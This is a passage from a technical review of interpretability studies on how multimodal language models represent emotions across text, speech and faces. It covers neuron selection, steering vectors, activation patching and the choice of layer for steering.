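Speech and face neurons were more common in the middle and later layers than in early ones. Late layers are close to the output, so neurons there could encode the model's choice of an answer, such as "anger", rather than anything about a voice or a face. Speech and face neurons would then overlap because the two tests have the same five answers.

*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* offers several replies to this objection. The researchers shuffled the options for each example, so "anger" might be option B for one face and option D for the next, and told the model to answer with the letter alone. Neurons that promote a particular letter or the output word "anger" therefore can't explain the results. The paper also reports that neurons selected for the same emotion from different datasets overlapped, and that they affected that emotion in the other modality.

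Shuffling rules out the simplest explanation, but the model must still classify the emotion as "anger" before it can select the right letter. Neurons that encode this classification would overlap and transfer just as neurons for perceived anger would. The selection procedure cannot separate the two kinds of neuron because it uses only correct answers, where the emotion the model chose always matches the one in the recording. The researchers partly accept this, describing the late neurons as possibly combining perceptual evidence with decisions about the emotion category.

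The method for counting firing gives a better reason to think that the neurons respond to the input. It excludes the positions of the instructions, so most of the remaining positions should belong to the sound or picture. If a recording takes up 75 positions and the answer one, a neuron that fires only at the answer has a firing rate, and therefore a score, of at most 1/76, or 0.013, so it would probably miss the cutoff. The selected neurons must usually respond differently to different emotions while the model is processing the recording or photograph. But they could still influence the result mainly at a later position, and if the question comes before the recording, the model could start forming an answer while processing the sound.

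Another possibility is that switching off neurons for the general concept of anger makes it harder for the model to choose "anger" from the written list of options, whether the question is about a voice or a face. The interventions, as the researchers define them, apply at every token position, including the one where that word appears in the list. Such an effect would extend the sharing to written words, but it would not show that the neurons help the model recognize anger in voices or faces.

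Examples that the model gets wrong could help show whether the neurons respond to the input or to the model's answer. If neurons selected using speech fire for an angry face that the model calls neutral, they are responding to the face. A second test could intervene only at the positions of the sound or picture, leaving the option list unchanged. Until such tests are done, the results support a shared representation of emotion categories that affects answers about both voices and faces, but its role in perception remains uncertain.

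The speech neurons may also respond partly to words, because the experiment did not separate them from the tone of voice.

### A comparison with different languages

Neurons, like probes, can fail to transfer because the examples changed rather than the modality. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured how well emotion neurons transfer between languages within speech. They selected neurons separately using speech from each of eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu, in MiniCPM, Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They then tested the neurons on those languages and four more.

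The selected sets overlapped little, with a Jaccard similarity below 0.10 for most pairs of languages. The rankings of all neurons were more similar across languages, with rank correlations of up to about 0.6 in MiniCPM. So small overlap is common even when the input is always speech, and it can hide similarity in the full rankings.

To estimate how much of a neuron's behavior was the same in every language, the researchers split its firing rate P into four parts:

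P = m + u(language) + b(emotion) + γ(language, emotion)

Here m is the neuron's usual rate, u is the shift for a language, b is the effect of the emotion in all languages, and γ is the remaining effect of a particular emotion in a particular language. The shared proportion is the variance of b divided by the combined variance of b and γ. Among the highest-scoring neurons, it ranged from 0.30 in Qwen to 0.59 in MiniCPM.

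Averaged over the models, the proportion of shared neurons was highest for neutral (0.52) and fear (0.50), but anger, happiness and sadness neurons had the largest effects. The researchers attribute this to how often the models recognized each emotion in the first place.

Selecting neurons using evidence from several languages usually worked better than using one. The researchers averaged each neuron's standardized scores over the eight languages and subtracted a small penalty for inconsistency. In Kimi-Audio, switching off the neurons selected this way lowered recognition of the matching emotion by 17.6 points more than recognition of other emotions, on average over twelve languages. The difference was 13.7 points for the best single language and only 7.2 for a stricter rule that ranked each neuron by its weakest score in any language. The same kind of averaging could be applied across voices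 and faces, since the study of speech and faces selected neurons separately for each modality.

The two studies also allow a direct comparison between changing the language and changing the modality. For English speech, the next table uses the same measure, which is the fall in recognition of the matching emotion minus the average fall for the other emotions, in percentage points.

| Source of the neurons | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiniCPM-o-4.5 |
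|---|---|---|
| English speech | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| Mandarin speech | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| Urdu speech | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Bengali speech | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Amharic speech | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Arabic speech | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Italian speech | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Polish speech | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| Faces | 8.4 | 4.9 |

In both models, neurons identified from faces had a larger effect on English speech than neurons identified from six of the seven other languages. Switching from voices to faces therefore reduced the effect no more than many changes of language did.

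The comparison favors faces somewhat. The target in the study of speech and faces was 100 examples per emotion, twice that of the multilingual study, and English neurons selected with the larger number had a larger effect in Qwen (13.5 points instead of 10.5). The models also recognize some emotions poorly in several of these languages, which left few correct examples for selecting neurons. Each language's recordings come from a single collection, some acted and others natural, so recording style may explain some of the loss between languages. Zhao and colleagues found that whether the speech was acted mattered at least as much as how closely the languages were related.

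## Steering tests: can an emotion vector from text change how a picture is read?

If a model uses one representation of sadness for both stories and faces, adding a sadness vector built from stories should make it more likely to call a face sad. Xing and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. In all three, text vectors changed the answers about faces roughly as much as vectors built from faces did, even though the two kinds of vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.25.

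### Adding a text vector to a picture

The researchers showed a model a photograph of a face, asked "How does this person feel?" and began the answer with "They feel". They recorded the probabilities of seven possible next words: "angry", "disgusted", "afraid", "happy", "sad", "surprised" and "neutral". They repeated the run while adding an emotion vector at every picture position, about two-thirds of the way through the model, using the steering formula given earlier with s = 0.5. They added nothing at the positions of the question or the answer. The vector could therefore affect the next word only if attention in the remaining layers carried its influence from the picture to the end of the sequence.

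Each test used 227 to 283 photographs that the model had classified correctly in an earlier run and that had not been used to build the vectors. For every photograph, the researchers injected each of the six emotion vectors in turn and measured the change in the log-probability of the injected emotion and the average change for the other five. An increase of 4.77 in natural logarithms multiplies a probability by about 118, but this may not change the model's answer, because a word that rises from 0.01 to 1.2 per cent is still very unlikely.

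Each pair of numbers in the table gives the change for the injected emotion, then the average change for the other five. The text vectors come from the stories that Qwen3-VL wrote.

| Model | Photographs | Cosine of text and image vectors | Text vector | Image vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | AffectNet | 0.25 | +4.77 / −1.09 | +4.96 / −1.43 | +0.19 / +0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL | RAF-DB | 0.24 | +6.07 / −1.37 | +5.34 / −1.55 | +0.25 / +0.29 |
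| InternVL3.5 | AffectNet | 0.24 | +1.88 / −0.36 | +2.19 / −0.52 | +0.11 / +0.11 |
| InternVL3.5 | RAF-DB | 0.23 | +2.40 / −0.47 | +1.88 / −0.40 | +0.07 / +0.07 |
| Ministral-3 | AffectNet | 0.20 | +1.20 / −0.23 | +1.29 / −0.19 | +0.02 / −0.02 |
| Ministral-3 | RAF-DB | 0.19 | +1.33 / −0.24 | +1.25 / −0.21 | +0.05 / −0.02 |

The text vectors had 86 to 128 per cent of the image vectors' effect. Random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. Subtracting the text vectors instead of adding them reversed the pattern. In Qwen3-VL on AffectNet, the subtracted emotion fell by 4.00 and the other five rose by 1.04.

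The fall in the other five emotions is less informative than it looks, because probabilities add up to 1. If one word gains a large share, the others together must lose the same amount.

In all three models, the text vectors moved the answers about RAF-DB faces further than RAF-DB's own vectors did. This is surprising because vectors from RAF-DB place disgust and fear next to different emotions than vectors from stories do, and most of these pairs failed the leave-one-emotion-out test. Text and image vectors can therefore share a causal role even when their arrangements match poorly.

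### What else the push changes

Xing and colleagues ran most of their further checks only on Qwen3-VL. Where they say which vectors they used, those vectors came from photographs, so the results apply to text vectors only if both kinds work the same way.

The researchers first checked whether steering disrupts all of the model's answers about a picture. Using RAF-DB face images, they asked about either the person's emotion or gender and counted how many answers changed.

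| Injected emotion | Emotion answers changed | Gender answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 79% | 2% |
| Sadness | 62% | 0% |
| Fear | 54% | 0% |
| Happiness | 38% | 4% |
| Surprise | 38% | 1% |
| Disgust | 13% | 3% |
| Average | 47% | 2% |

Accuracy on emotion fell from 98.2 to 52.7 per cent, while accuracy on gender fell only from 96.1 to 95.0, so steering did not disrupt the model's answers in general. However, gender may be harder to disrupt because it has only two possible answers and the model may be more confident about it to begin with. An attribute with more categories, such as age group, would be a stricter comparison.

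Steering can change a model's answer without producing the intended emotion, and an average change in log-probability can hide such failures. On a broader set of 3,500 AffectNet photographs, the disgust vector changed the answer to "disgusted" for only 32, or under 1 per cent. The other five vectors succeeded on 14 to 60 per cent of the photographs tested.

Adding a vector shows what the model can respond to, but not what it normally relies on. To test what it relies on, the researchers took the activations at the picture positions and subtracted their components along the five dimensions that the six vectors span, using the same kind of subtraction the Anthropic team used to remove neutral components from its vectors. Recognition accuracy fell from 98.6 to 78.1 per cent on AffectNet faces and from 99.3 to 81.4 per cent on RAF-DB faces. Removing five random dimensions left accuracy at about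 99 per cent on both. Removing a single emotion vector reduced accuracy less, to 90.2 and 94.6 per cent.

So the model ordinarily uses these directions to recognize emotions in faces, but it still does fairly well without them. Some of the information about emotion may lie in other directions, and some may have reached the question and answer positions in earlier layers, where the intervention would miss it.

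This test removed the span of the image vectors. Removing the span of the text vectors while the model processes photographs of faces would better test whether the representations are shared. If this reduced emotion recognition more than removing random dimensions did, the model would be using directions found in stories to recognize emotions in photographs.

### How vectors with a low cosine can have equal effects

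Two vectors with a cosine of 0.25 can each have half their length along a common direction, as the geometric comparison showed. A simple example shows how that could give them the same effect. Let c, a and b be three perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that

text vector = 0.5c + 0.87a  
image vector = 0.5c + 0.87b

Both vectors have length 1 and share only the component along c. Suppose the later layers respond to c but not to a or b, and the log-probability of the emotion rises by 10 times the component along c. Both vectors then raise it by 5, although three-quarters of each vector's squared length comes from components they don't share.

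The example also implies that injecting only the shared part of a vector should produce the whole effect, and injecting only the remainder should produce none. Xing and colleagues split Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors in a similar way, using the shared emotion subspace they built by averaging vectors over all models and sources. The next table compares the example with their measurements. The example uses a factor of 10 to match the scale of the real effects, so only the pattern is a prediction.

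| Injected vector | Component along c in the example | Effect in the example | Effect in Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text vector | 0.5 | 5 | 4.77 |
| Image vector | 0.5 | 5 | 4.96 |
| Shared part of the image vector | 0.5 | 5 | 5.14 |
| Remainder of the image vector | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Random vector | about 0.02 | about 0.2 | 0.19 |

Steering with the shared part alone still produces the effect, while the remainder produces little of it, as the example predicts. Length does not explain the difference. The shared part was on average 0.69 or 0.77 as long as the original vector, depending on the pictures used to align the models, and the remainder was about 0.72 or 0.64 as long. When the researchers scaled both parts to length 1, the shared part raised the injected emotion by 5.39 and the remainder by 1.00. Remainders assigned to the wrong emotions had an effect of only 0.12, so the remainder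 still contains a little emotion information.

This result also counts against the possibility that text and image vectors happen to lead to the same answer through separate mechanisms, with the later layers responding to each differently. If that were the case, the remainder of the image vector should have kept much of its effect.

This argument has a gap, because the shared subspace averages over four sources of pictures and three of stories, and so includes whatever the picture sources have in common with each other. That may be why the shared part of the AffectNet vectors is longer than the 0.5 in the example. Projecting the image vectors onto the span of the text vectors alone would show whether the part common to text and images is the part that steers the model.

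The example also assumes that effects grow in proportion to the push, but they grow more slowly. Stretching the shared part to length 1 should have raised its effect from 5.14 to at least 6.7, but it reached only 5.39. At a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the image vector raised the injected emotion by 1.66, which is a third of the full effect rather than the fifth that proportional growth predicts. When effects level off like this, two vectors with quite different shared components can end up with similar scores. But levelling off cannot explain the match between text and image vectors in every model. In Ministral-3, the same push at an earlier layer had almost twice the effect on RAF-DB faces, so text and image vectors could still have differed at the usual layer.

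*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically distinct vectors produced indistinguishable behavior in tests of two language models and five traits. The paper concludes that successful steering does not by itself show that a vector represents a particular concept. In the example, adding any amount of a or b to a vector would not change the answer, so behavior alone could not reveal whether the vector contained them. Equal effects therefore show that the text vector contains something the model responds to in the same way, but not that the vector is the model's representation of sadness in faces. The split into parts gives some idea of where that something lies.

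The common component may also be much smaller than in the example. A cosine of 0.04 would be hard to tell from zero on most charts, yet it could come from two vectors that each have a component of 0.2 in the same direction. This may matter for the model Emu3.5. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that vectors transferred between its text and image output despite cosines near zero for almost every concept.

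### Do the vectors merely promote emotion words?

Even if the shared component is unrelated to faces, attention could copy it from the picture positions to the end of the sequence, where it would make the word "angry" more likely whatever the picture showed. The experiment would then show that there is a common direction for naming anger, but not that text vectors change how the model interprets a face.

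This explanation is plausible because the vectors promote emotion words when researchers pass them directly through the output layer. In Qwen3-VL, the story vector for fear promotes "fearful" and Chinese words for being afraid, and the image vector for happiness promotes "smiles" and "smiling". Adding image vectors at the two words "They feel" also raised the injected emotion by 4.73 on AffectNet, nearly as much as adding them at the picture did.

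Adding the vectors at the picture positions made the five emotions other than the injected one less likely, so the vectors do not simply make the model talk about emotions in general. Adding them at the question's positions instead raised the injected emotion by 2.27 on AffectNet and raised the other five slightly too.

The word lists for text and image vectors also differ considerably. For sadness, Qwen3-VL's story vector promotes Chinese words for loneliness, while its image vector promotes words for crying and tears. For surprise, the story vector promotes "suddenly", while the image vector promotes "surprise" and words for curiosity. If each vector only promoted the words on its own list, we might expect their effects on the seven answer words to differ more.

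Disgust fits the word-promotion account better. The AffectNet vector for disgust promotes Chinese words for the mouth, eyebrows, discomfort and dislike, and it hardly ever makes the model answer "disgusted". The story vector promotes "disgusting", so if it turned many more answers into "disgusted", word promotion would be a likely reason. The published results for text vectors are averages over the six emotions, so they don't show whether this happens.

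Xing and colleagues also asked whether "safe" or "dangerous" fitted the picture better, a judgment that needs no emotion word. On AffectNet, the anger vector shifted the log-odds towards "dangerous" by 1.42, which cuts the odds of "safe" to about a quarter. The fear vector shifted them in the same direction by 1.13, while the happiness vector shifted them towards "safe" by 0.59. On RAF-DB, the shift for anger was 2.60. Sadness and disgust are also unpleasant, but their effects were small and changed direction between the two datasets, so the shift does not simply follow valence.

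These results rule out the narrowest form of the objection, that the vectors promote only the names of emotions. The vectors could still be promoting a broader set of related words, since one that promotes "brutal" may well promote "dangerous" too.

When the researchers let Qwen3-VL continue its answer with an image vector applied to the picture, its written explanations changed. At first, this looks like better evidence. Without the vector, the model described one face as showing extreme fear, shock or terror, and pointed to wide, bulging eyes. With the anger vector, it described extreme anger or rage and mentioned eyebrows drawn together. With the happiness vector, it described a gentle smile on a face it had otherwise called uncomfortable or irritated. None of the 630 continuations for each dataset became repetitive.

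But a language model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once it has written that a person is angry, it may mention drawn eyebrows even if the vector hasn't changed how it processes the face. To test for this, researchers could force the model to write "angry" without adding a vector and see whether it mentions the same eyebrows. They could also add the vector and ask about the mouth before any emotion comes up.

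The evidence that most favors the word-promotion account comes from tests in which the researchers kept the picture and the vector the same but asked how the assistant felt, or how a third party who was not in the picture felt. On AffectNet, the injected emotion rose by 2.37 for the person shown, 1.61 for the assistant and 1.63 for the third party, so about 70 per cent of the effect remained when the question was not about the face. A real photograph of an angry person might also influence answers about someone else, and comparing the two effects would show whether the vector acts like such a photograph. Without that comparison, the vector seems to add anger to the whole context and somewhat more to the person in the picture.

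An earlier study of other visual concepts gives some reason to think that text vectors can do more than make related words more likely. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a direction for "red" from Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model. They added it at the image positions of PaliGemma2-10B, a vision-language model built on Gemma-2-9B, while it processed a yellow-orange image. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate step suggests that the vector combined with the color in the image, although the words "orange" and "red" are also closely related.

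Gan and colleagues also built vectors for general concepts such as spatial relations and counting. These vectors cannot raise accuracy by making one particular word more likely, because the right answer varies between questions. When they added the vectors only at the picture positions of three models, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points and improved in five of six cases. The published percentages fit a test of 150 questions, so these are changes of one to five answers. The mostly positive changes support an effect on how models process pictures, but they are too small to be strong evidence.

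The results support a common representation of emotion that affects more than which label the model chooses. We don't yet know whether a story vector changes what the model extracts from a face. Using the shuffled, lettered options from the neuron experiments would be a simple way to rule out that the vector just makes emotion words more likely directly.

### Vectors from other models

Steering can also work with a vector from a different model. When Xing and colleagues added Ministral-3's AffectNet vectors directly to Qwen3-VL, the vectors raised the injected emotion by only 0.04. They raised it by 4.11 when first converted with the mapping learned from neutral faces, and by 3.33 with the mapping learned from ImageNet pictures.

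The same mappings also worked for vectors that Ministral-3 had produced from stories. In Qwen3-VL, these vectors raised the injected emotion by 2.83 and 3.01. They transferred between models and from text to pictures, even though the mappings used no emotion labels. The consensus vectors also worked in Gemma-3-12B, which had not contributed to them. At a strength of only 0.1, they raised the injected emotion by up to 3.59, compared with 3.66 for Gemma's own vectors.

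The results for the related models InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL add some support to the worked example. Without any mapping, InternVL3.5's story vectors raised the injected emotion in Qwen3-VL by 4.45. With the ImageNet mapping, they still raised it by 3.21, even though the mapping greatly reduces their cosine with Qwen3-VL's own story vectors. So the parts of a story vector that this mapping misplaces seem to contribute little to its effect on how the model reads faces.

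### Combinations without a test

These experiments test only whether text vectors change how a model interprets images. Xing and colleagues did not add image vectors while a model read a story, and they leave speech to future work. No one appears to have published a test of whether a text vector changes how a model interprets a voice, whether a voice vector changes how it interprets a face, or the reverse of either.

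Some related experiments come close to this test. The neuron study found that units selected from voices affect the recognition of faces, but it tested sets of neurons rather than vectors. Wang and colleagues steered a model that accepts text, audio and images, but they targeted the text it wrote rather than its interpretation of sounds or pictures. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that vectors built from emotional speech change a speech model's voice, with random vectors as a control, but that experiment tested only audio.

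Researchers could run the missing tests on Qwen2.5-Omni. They could build a sadness vector from stories, add it at the roughly 75 positions of a three-second recording of "the keys are on the table" and ask the model how the speaker feels. They should report the results for each emotion separately, because probes in this model transferred between modalities mainly through valence and arousal. An anger vector built from stories might make the model more likely to answer "angry", or it might raise the probability of "angry" and "afraid" equally.

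## Layer-by-layer tracing: where emotion enters, can be read and can be changed

Xing and colleagues showed that a push at the picture positions changes the answer about a face, but did not show which layers normally carry emotion from the picture to the last position. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced this route in Qwen3-VL-4B, whose 36 layers are numbered 0 to 35.

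### A picture that changes the tone of a story

The researchers showed the model a picture and asked it to continue an unrelated, neutral text such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket." The continuation mentioned relief and a smile after a happy picture, and loneliness after a sad one. The text was the same each time, so the difference had to come from the picture.

An image generator produced a neutral version of every emotional picture, with the same subject, background and style. The vision encoder's vectors for the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Face-recognition networks gave lower similarities, from 0.34 to 0.53, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for random pairs, so the editing may have changed more than the expression on some faces.

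Several different words can be right in a continuation, so the researchers had a language model extract its emotion words and place them on several standard "emotion wheels", which group related words. The hit rate is the share of wheels on which the target emotion appears. The researchers used 250 pairs of pictures to build emotion vectors for four emotions, and another 250 pairs to trace them.

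### Saliency, the logit lens and activation patching

Zhang and colleagues divided the input into the picture positions, the last position, and the text positions in between, which they call the query. They used three methods to trace information about emotion from one group to the next.

Saliency estimates how much each attention link matters by multiplying its attention weight by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect a chosen score. Here, the score is how closely the model's activations match the emotion vector. A link with a large weight but no effect on the score has a saliency of zero. In layers 8 to 18, links from the picture to the query became much more important. From layer 19 onward, links from the query to the last position dominated. There was also a weaker direct link from the picture to the last position between layers 14 and 21.

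The logit lens shows which words an activation would favor if the model stopped at that layer. Normally the model multiplies only its final activation by the output matrix W to score every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier activation:

word scores at layer ℓ = W · h(ℓ)

At picture positions in the first eight layers, the lens spread its scores over many unrelated words. The researchers suggest that these layers convert the picture into a format the language model can use. The lens linked the anger vector to words such as "aggressive" more strongly at layer 19 than at the final layer.

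Of the three methods, only activation patching changes the model's activations. The researchers ran the model on the neutral picture, but replaced the activations at some positions and layers with those from the emotional picture. If the continuation became emotional, the copied activations were enough to produce the effect. The table shows which positions had the largest effect in each group of layers.

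| Layers | Most effective positions | Rise in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Picture | 15.0% |
| 8–18 | Query | 16.2% |
| 19–35 | Last | 17.3% |

The first and last rows are not surprising. The two runs differ only in the picture, so copying its early activations is almost the same as showing the model the emotional picture, and the late activations at the last position directly determine the first word of the continuation. The middle row is more informative. Much of the emotion seems to pass through the positions of the neutral text, even though attention could have carried it straight from the picture to the last position.

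The researchers also tested a more specific emotion, "hopeful", by counting how often the word appeared. They report the same sequence, but in the middle layers the word's frequency was 0.027 for the query, 0.024 for the last position and 0.022 for the picture. These differences are too small to confirm the sequence for subtler emotions.

### Why layer 19 matters

Zhang and colleagues then added the emotion vectors to one layer at a time while the model processed neutral pictures. The vectors were most effective in layers 16 to 22. At layer 19, the anger vector raised the hit rate by about 40 per cent of its starting value, so a rate of 20 per cent would have risen to 28 per cent.

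Layer 19 is also where saliency shifts from the picture-to-query links to the query-to-last links. The researchers interpret this layer as the point where the model has gathered the emotion from the picture but not yet turned it into text. The weak effect in early layers is poor evidence for this interpretation, because the early vectors were probably short and the researchers added a fixed fraction of each vector without adjusting for its length. They measured the vectors at the last position, which little of the picture's emotion has reached in the early layers. This objection does not apply to the late layers, where the vectors should be longer but still worked less well.

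Different attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, were important before and after this point. To find them, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time and measured how far the activations moved from the neutral run towards the emotional one:

restoration = (patched − neutral) / (emotional − neutral)

Each term is the cosine similarity with the emotion vector, so 1 means full restoration. Few of the heads that shaped the activations at layer 19 were important for all four emotions, though sadness, anger and fear had some in common. The heads that shaped the final layer were mostly the same for every emotion. The neurons also changed across layers. For anger, those active before layer 19 were associated with words for situations, such as "killing", and those active later were associated with the word "angry".

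The researchers also strengthened these heads' attention to the picture and amplified the neurons. The average score on nine emotion-recognition datasets rose from 58.1 to 64.8. But some of the gain may come from increased attention to pictures in general. On one dataset, strengthening the selected heads alone raised the hit rate from 53.9 to 59.1, while strengthening the same number of random heads raised it to 56.4, almost half the gain. Amplifying random neurons produced about a fifth of the gain from amplifying the selected ones.

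The three stages are also less strictly sequential than they seem. Xing and colleagues changed answers about faces by adding vectors at the picture positions about two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-VL-8B, well after the stage where emotion supposedly moves to the query. The larger model may work differently, and naming a feeling is a different task from continuing a story. But attention must still be able to retrieve emotion from the picture at that depth.

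The experiments used only pictures as the source of emotion. Replacing the sad picture before the neutral text with a sad sentence would show whether emotion from text passes through the same heads and produces the same vector at layer 19.

### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Researchers often add a steering vector at the layer where a probe works best. Wang and colleagues tested this practice in three omni-modal models. At each layer, they measured how well probes trained on audio and images transferred to text, then compared this with how much adding an emotion vector at that layer changed the model's written output. The steering test for Qwen2.5-Omni used 16,800 generated texts.

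| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probe | Best layer for steering | Gap | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count reading and steering as separate if their best layers were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between them was below 0.30. All three models had a gap that large, but none had a correlation that low. Layers where a probe works well therefore tend to be somewhat better for steering, even though the best layers for reading and steering are far apart.

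Comparing where two measures peak can also exaggerate the difference between layers. In Qwen, the probe was most accurate at layer 27 and steering worked best at layer 20, but the probe had already reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy by layer 20. With a best accuracy of about 0.56 on 125 texts, the remaining 5 per cent is three or four texts. Layer 20 is therefore nearly as good as layer 27 for reading emotion, and the clearer finding is that layer 27 is bad for steering.

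Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best in the same band of layers in all three models, between 48 and 74 per cent of the way through. Three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about 17 per cent of the time, so three models are not enough to establish a rule. MiniCPM also adds little support, because it barely responds to steering and its best layer is therefore hard to identify. Adding the joy vector at four of its layers together raised the probability of joy by only 0.022 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.064 to 0.122).

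Zhang and colleagues' result is more helpful, because layer 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B is 54 per cent of the way through the model, within the band. They used a different model, different vectors and a different measure of success.

### The 26-fold gap

Wang and colleagues' main result is that steering Qwen2.5-Omni at the right layers is about 26 times as effective as steering it where the probe works best. The next table shows how much each intervention changed the probability of joy in the text, according to a separate classifier.

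| Layers at which the vector was added | Change with joy vector | 95% confidence interval | Change with random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The figure of 26 comes from dividing 0.549 by 0.021, which compares four layers with one. Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 gives a ratio of about seven, and the remaining factor of 3.6 comes from using four layers instead of one. The interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

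The researchers argue that the position of the layers matters more than their number. The two ratios support this, but in absolute terms, moving from layer 27 to layer 18 raised the probability of joy by 0.13, while moving from layer 18 to the four layers raised it by 0.40. Adding the vector at four late layers would have better separated the effect of position from that of number.

Neither ratio is precise, because the effect at layer 27 could be zero or as high as 0.128. If it were 0.1, the ratio between the single layers would be 1.5. The 28-layer test gives somewhat better evidence that layer 18 works, with a rise of 0.194 over 100 generated texts. However, picking the best of 28 noisy results tends to overstate the effect. The best single-layer effects for anger and sadness were only 0.079 and 0.040.

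Steering at layer 27 is likely to have little effect because it is Qwen's last layer. No later layer can process a vector added to its output, so the vector can only change word scores directly. The failure of steering there shows that readable information can come too late to be useful for steering, but it is weaker evidence about whether reading and steering differ among the middle layers.

### From a changeable state to a chosen word

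To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track how the words for joy, anger and sadness ranked at each layer of Qwen. The target word typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary through layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. They propose a sequence in which steering is most effective at layer 19, the probe levels off at layer 20, and the output word is determined at layer 23. On this account, steering works best when the emotion is already present but the output word is not yet determined.

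The first two steps are too close to separate. Steering peaks at layer 18 with a weaker push and layer 20 with a stronger one, while the sequence uses 19. If the true peak is at layer 20, steering peaks at the same layer where reading levels off. The researchers had predicted that the steering peak would fall within four layers of the model's commitment to a word. That prediction holds if the peak is at layer 19 or 20, but not 18. There is stronger evidence that the emotion becomes readable before the word becomes visible, although part of that gap may come from the logit lens, which works poorly on earlier layers.

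The researchers express their explanation as a two-factor model:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, P(L) − θ) × max(0, M − L − τ)

Here P(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, M is the index of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. The first factor requires enough information about the emotion, and the second requires enough later layers to act on it. At layer 27 of Qwen, M − L is zero, so the predicted effect is zero however accurate the probe is.

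| Model | θ | τ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The successes are weak evidence, because the researchers chose both thresholds separately for each model, which makes it easy to match a single layer number. The failure in MiniCPM is more informative. The probe's accuracy peaks at layer 10 and the number of remaining layers keeps falling, so the product cannot exceed its layer 10 value at any later layer. No choice of thresholds could therefore have predicted a peak at layer 19. The researchers suggest that a third factor determines when a representation can be steered, but they have no independent way to measure it.

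### When pictures and sounds start to resemble text

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* takes its name from a theory that one region of the human brain combines meaning from the different senses. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* predicts that a language model's middle layers play a similar role. Its basic test is whether a picture's activations are closer to those of its own caption than to those of an unrelated one:

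similarity(picture, own caption) > similarity(picture, other caption)

Both captions are text, so the modality gap affects them about equally and largely cancels out. The vision-language models LLaVA and Chameleon passed this test on average across 1,000 pictures. The audio model SALMONN also passed on average across 1,000 sound clips with labels such as "duck quacking", and the similarity was clearest in its middle layers.

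The researchers also tested whether the common space affects answers. They showed Chameleon a picture with two colors and replaced the activations for one of them using the output vector for a different color word. The model's answers reliably changed to the new color. Altering only part of the picture helped check that the word was not making the model name that color everywhere. The experiment supports a causal role for the common space in answers about color, but it did not test emotions.

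Several studies using the logit lens have found that image representations come to resemble word representations fairly late in the model. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the lens could not identify objects above chance until the middle layers. But the depth varies by object. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens gave no useful words for positions showing a plate until the middle layers, but gave the right words almost immediately for positions showing a hat and a bowl.

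Other methods find a resemblance much earlier. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared picture activations with those of words in millions of captions, taken from several layers of the same language model. It found an interpretable match for 68 per cent of picture positions, averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, compared with 24 per cent for the logit lens. Picture vectors entering the language model already resembled text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than those of text that had just entered.

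This could explain much of the disagreement. The logit lens tests whether an activation is in the format the output layer uses, so it can miss meaning in another format. So the scattered words that Zhang and colleagues found in early layers do not show that the model still had to convert the picture into a usable form. The lens can also mislead in late layers, where *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that it often turned picture activations into punctuation and words such as "a" and "in". Removing a component common to text revealed words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

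Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested concepts including emotions in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They took the vector for a word at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image's activations pointed in a similar direction. If another model, GPT-5, could then recognize the concept in the image, the word and the image must have had something in common at that layer.

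GPT-5 recognised emotions 30 to 60 per cent of the time at layers 1, 5 and 10. It could have scored 20 per cent by always naming the same emotion, because there were only five and the question told it to look for one. Some of the images for the concepts tested also contained written words. Recognition fell sharply for nearly all concepts at layers 15 and 20. The method can also fail to find an image that exists, so this fall doesn't necessarily mean that text and images separate at those layers. Recognition did not fall in InternVL3-8B, which Wybitul and colleagues tested only on animals.

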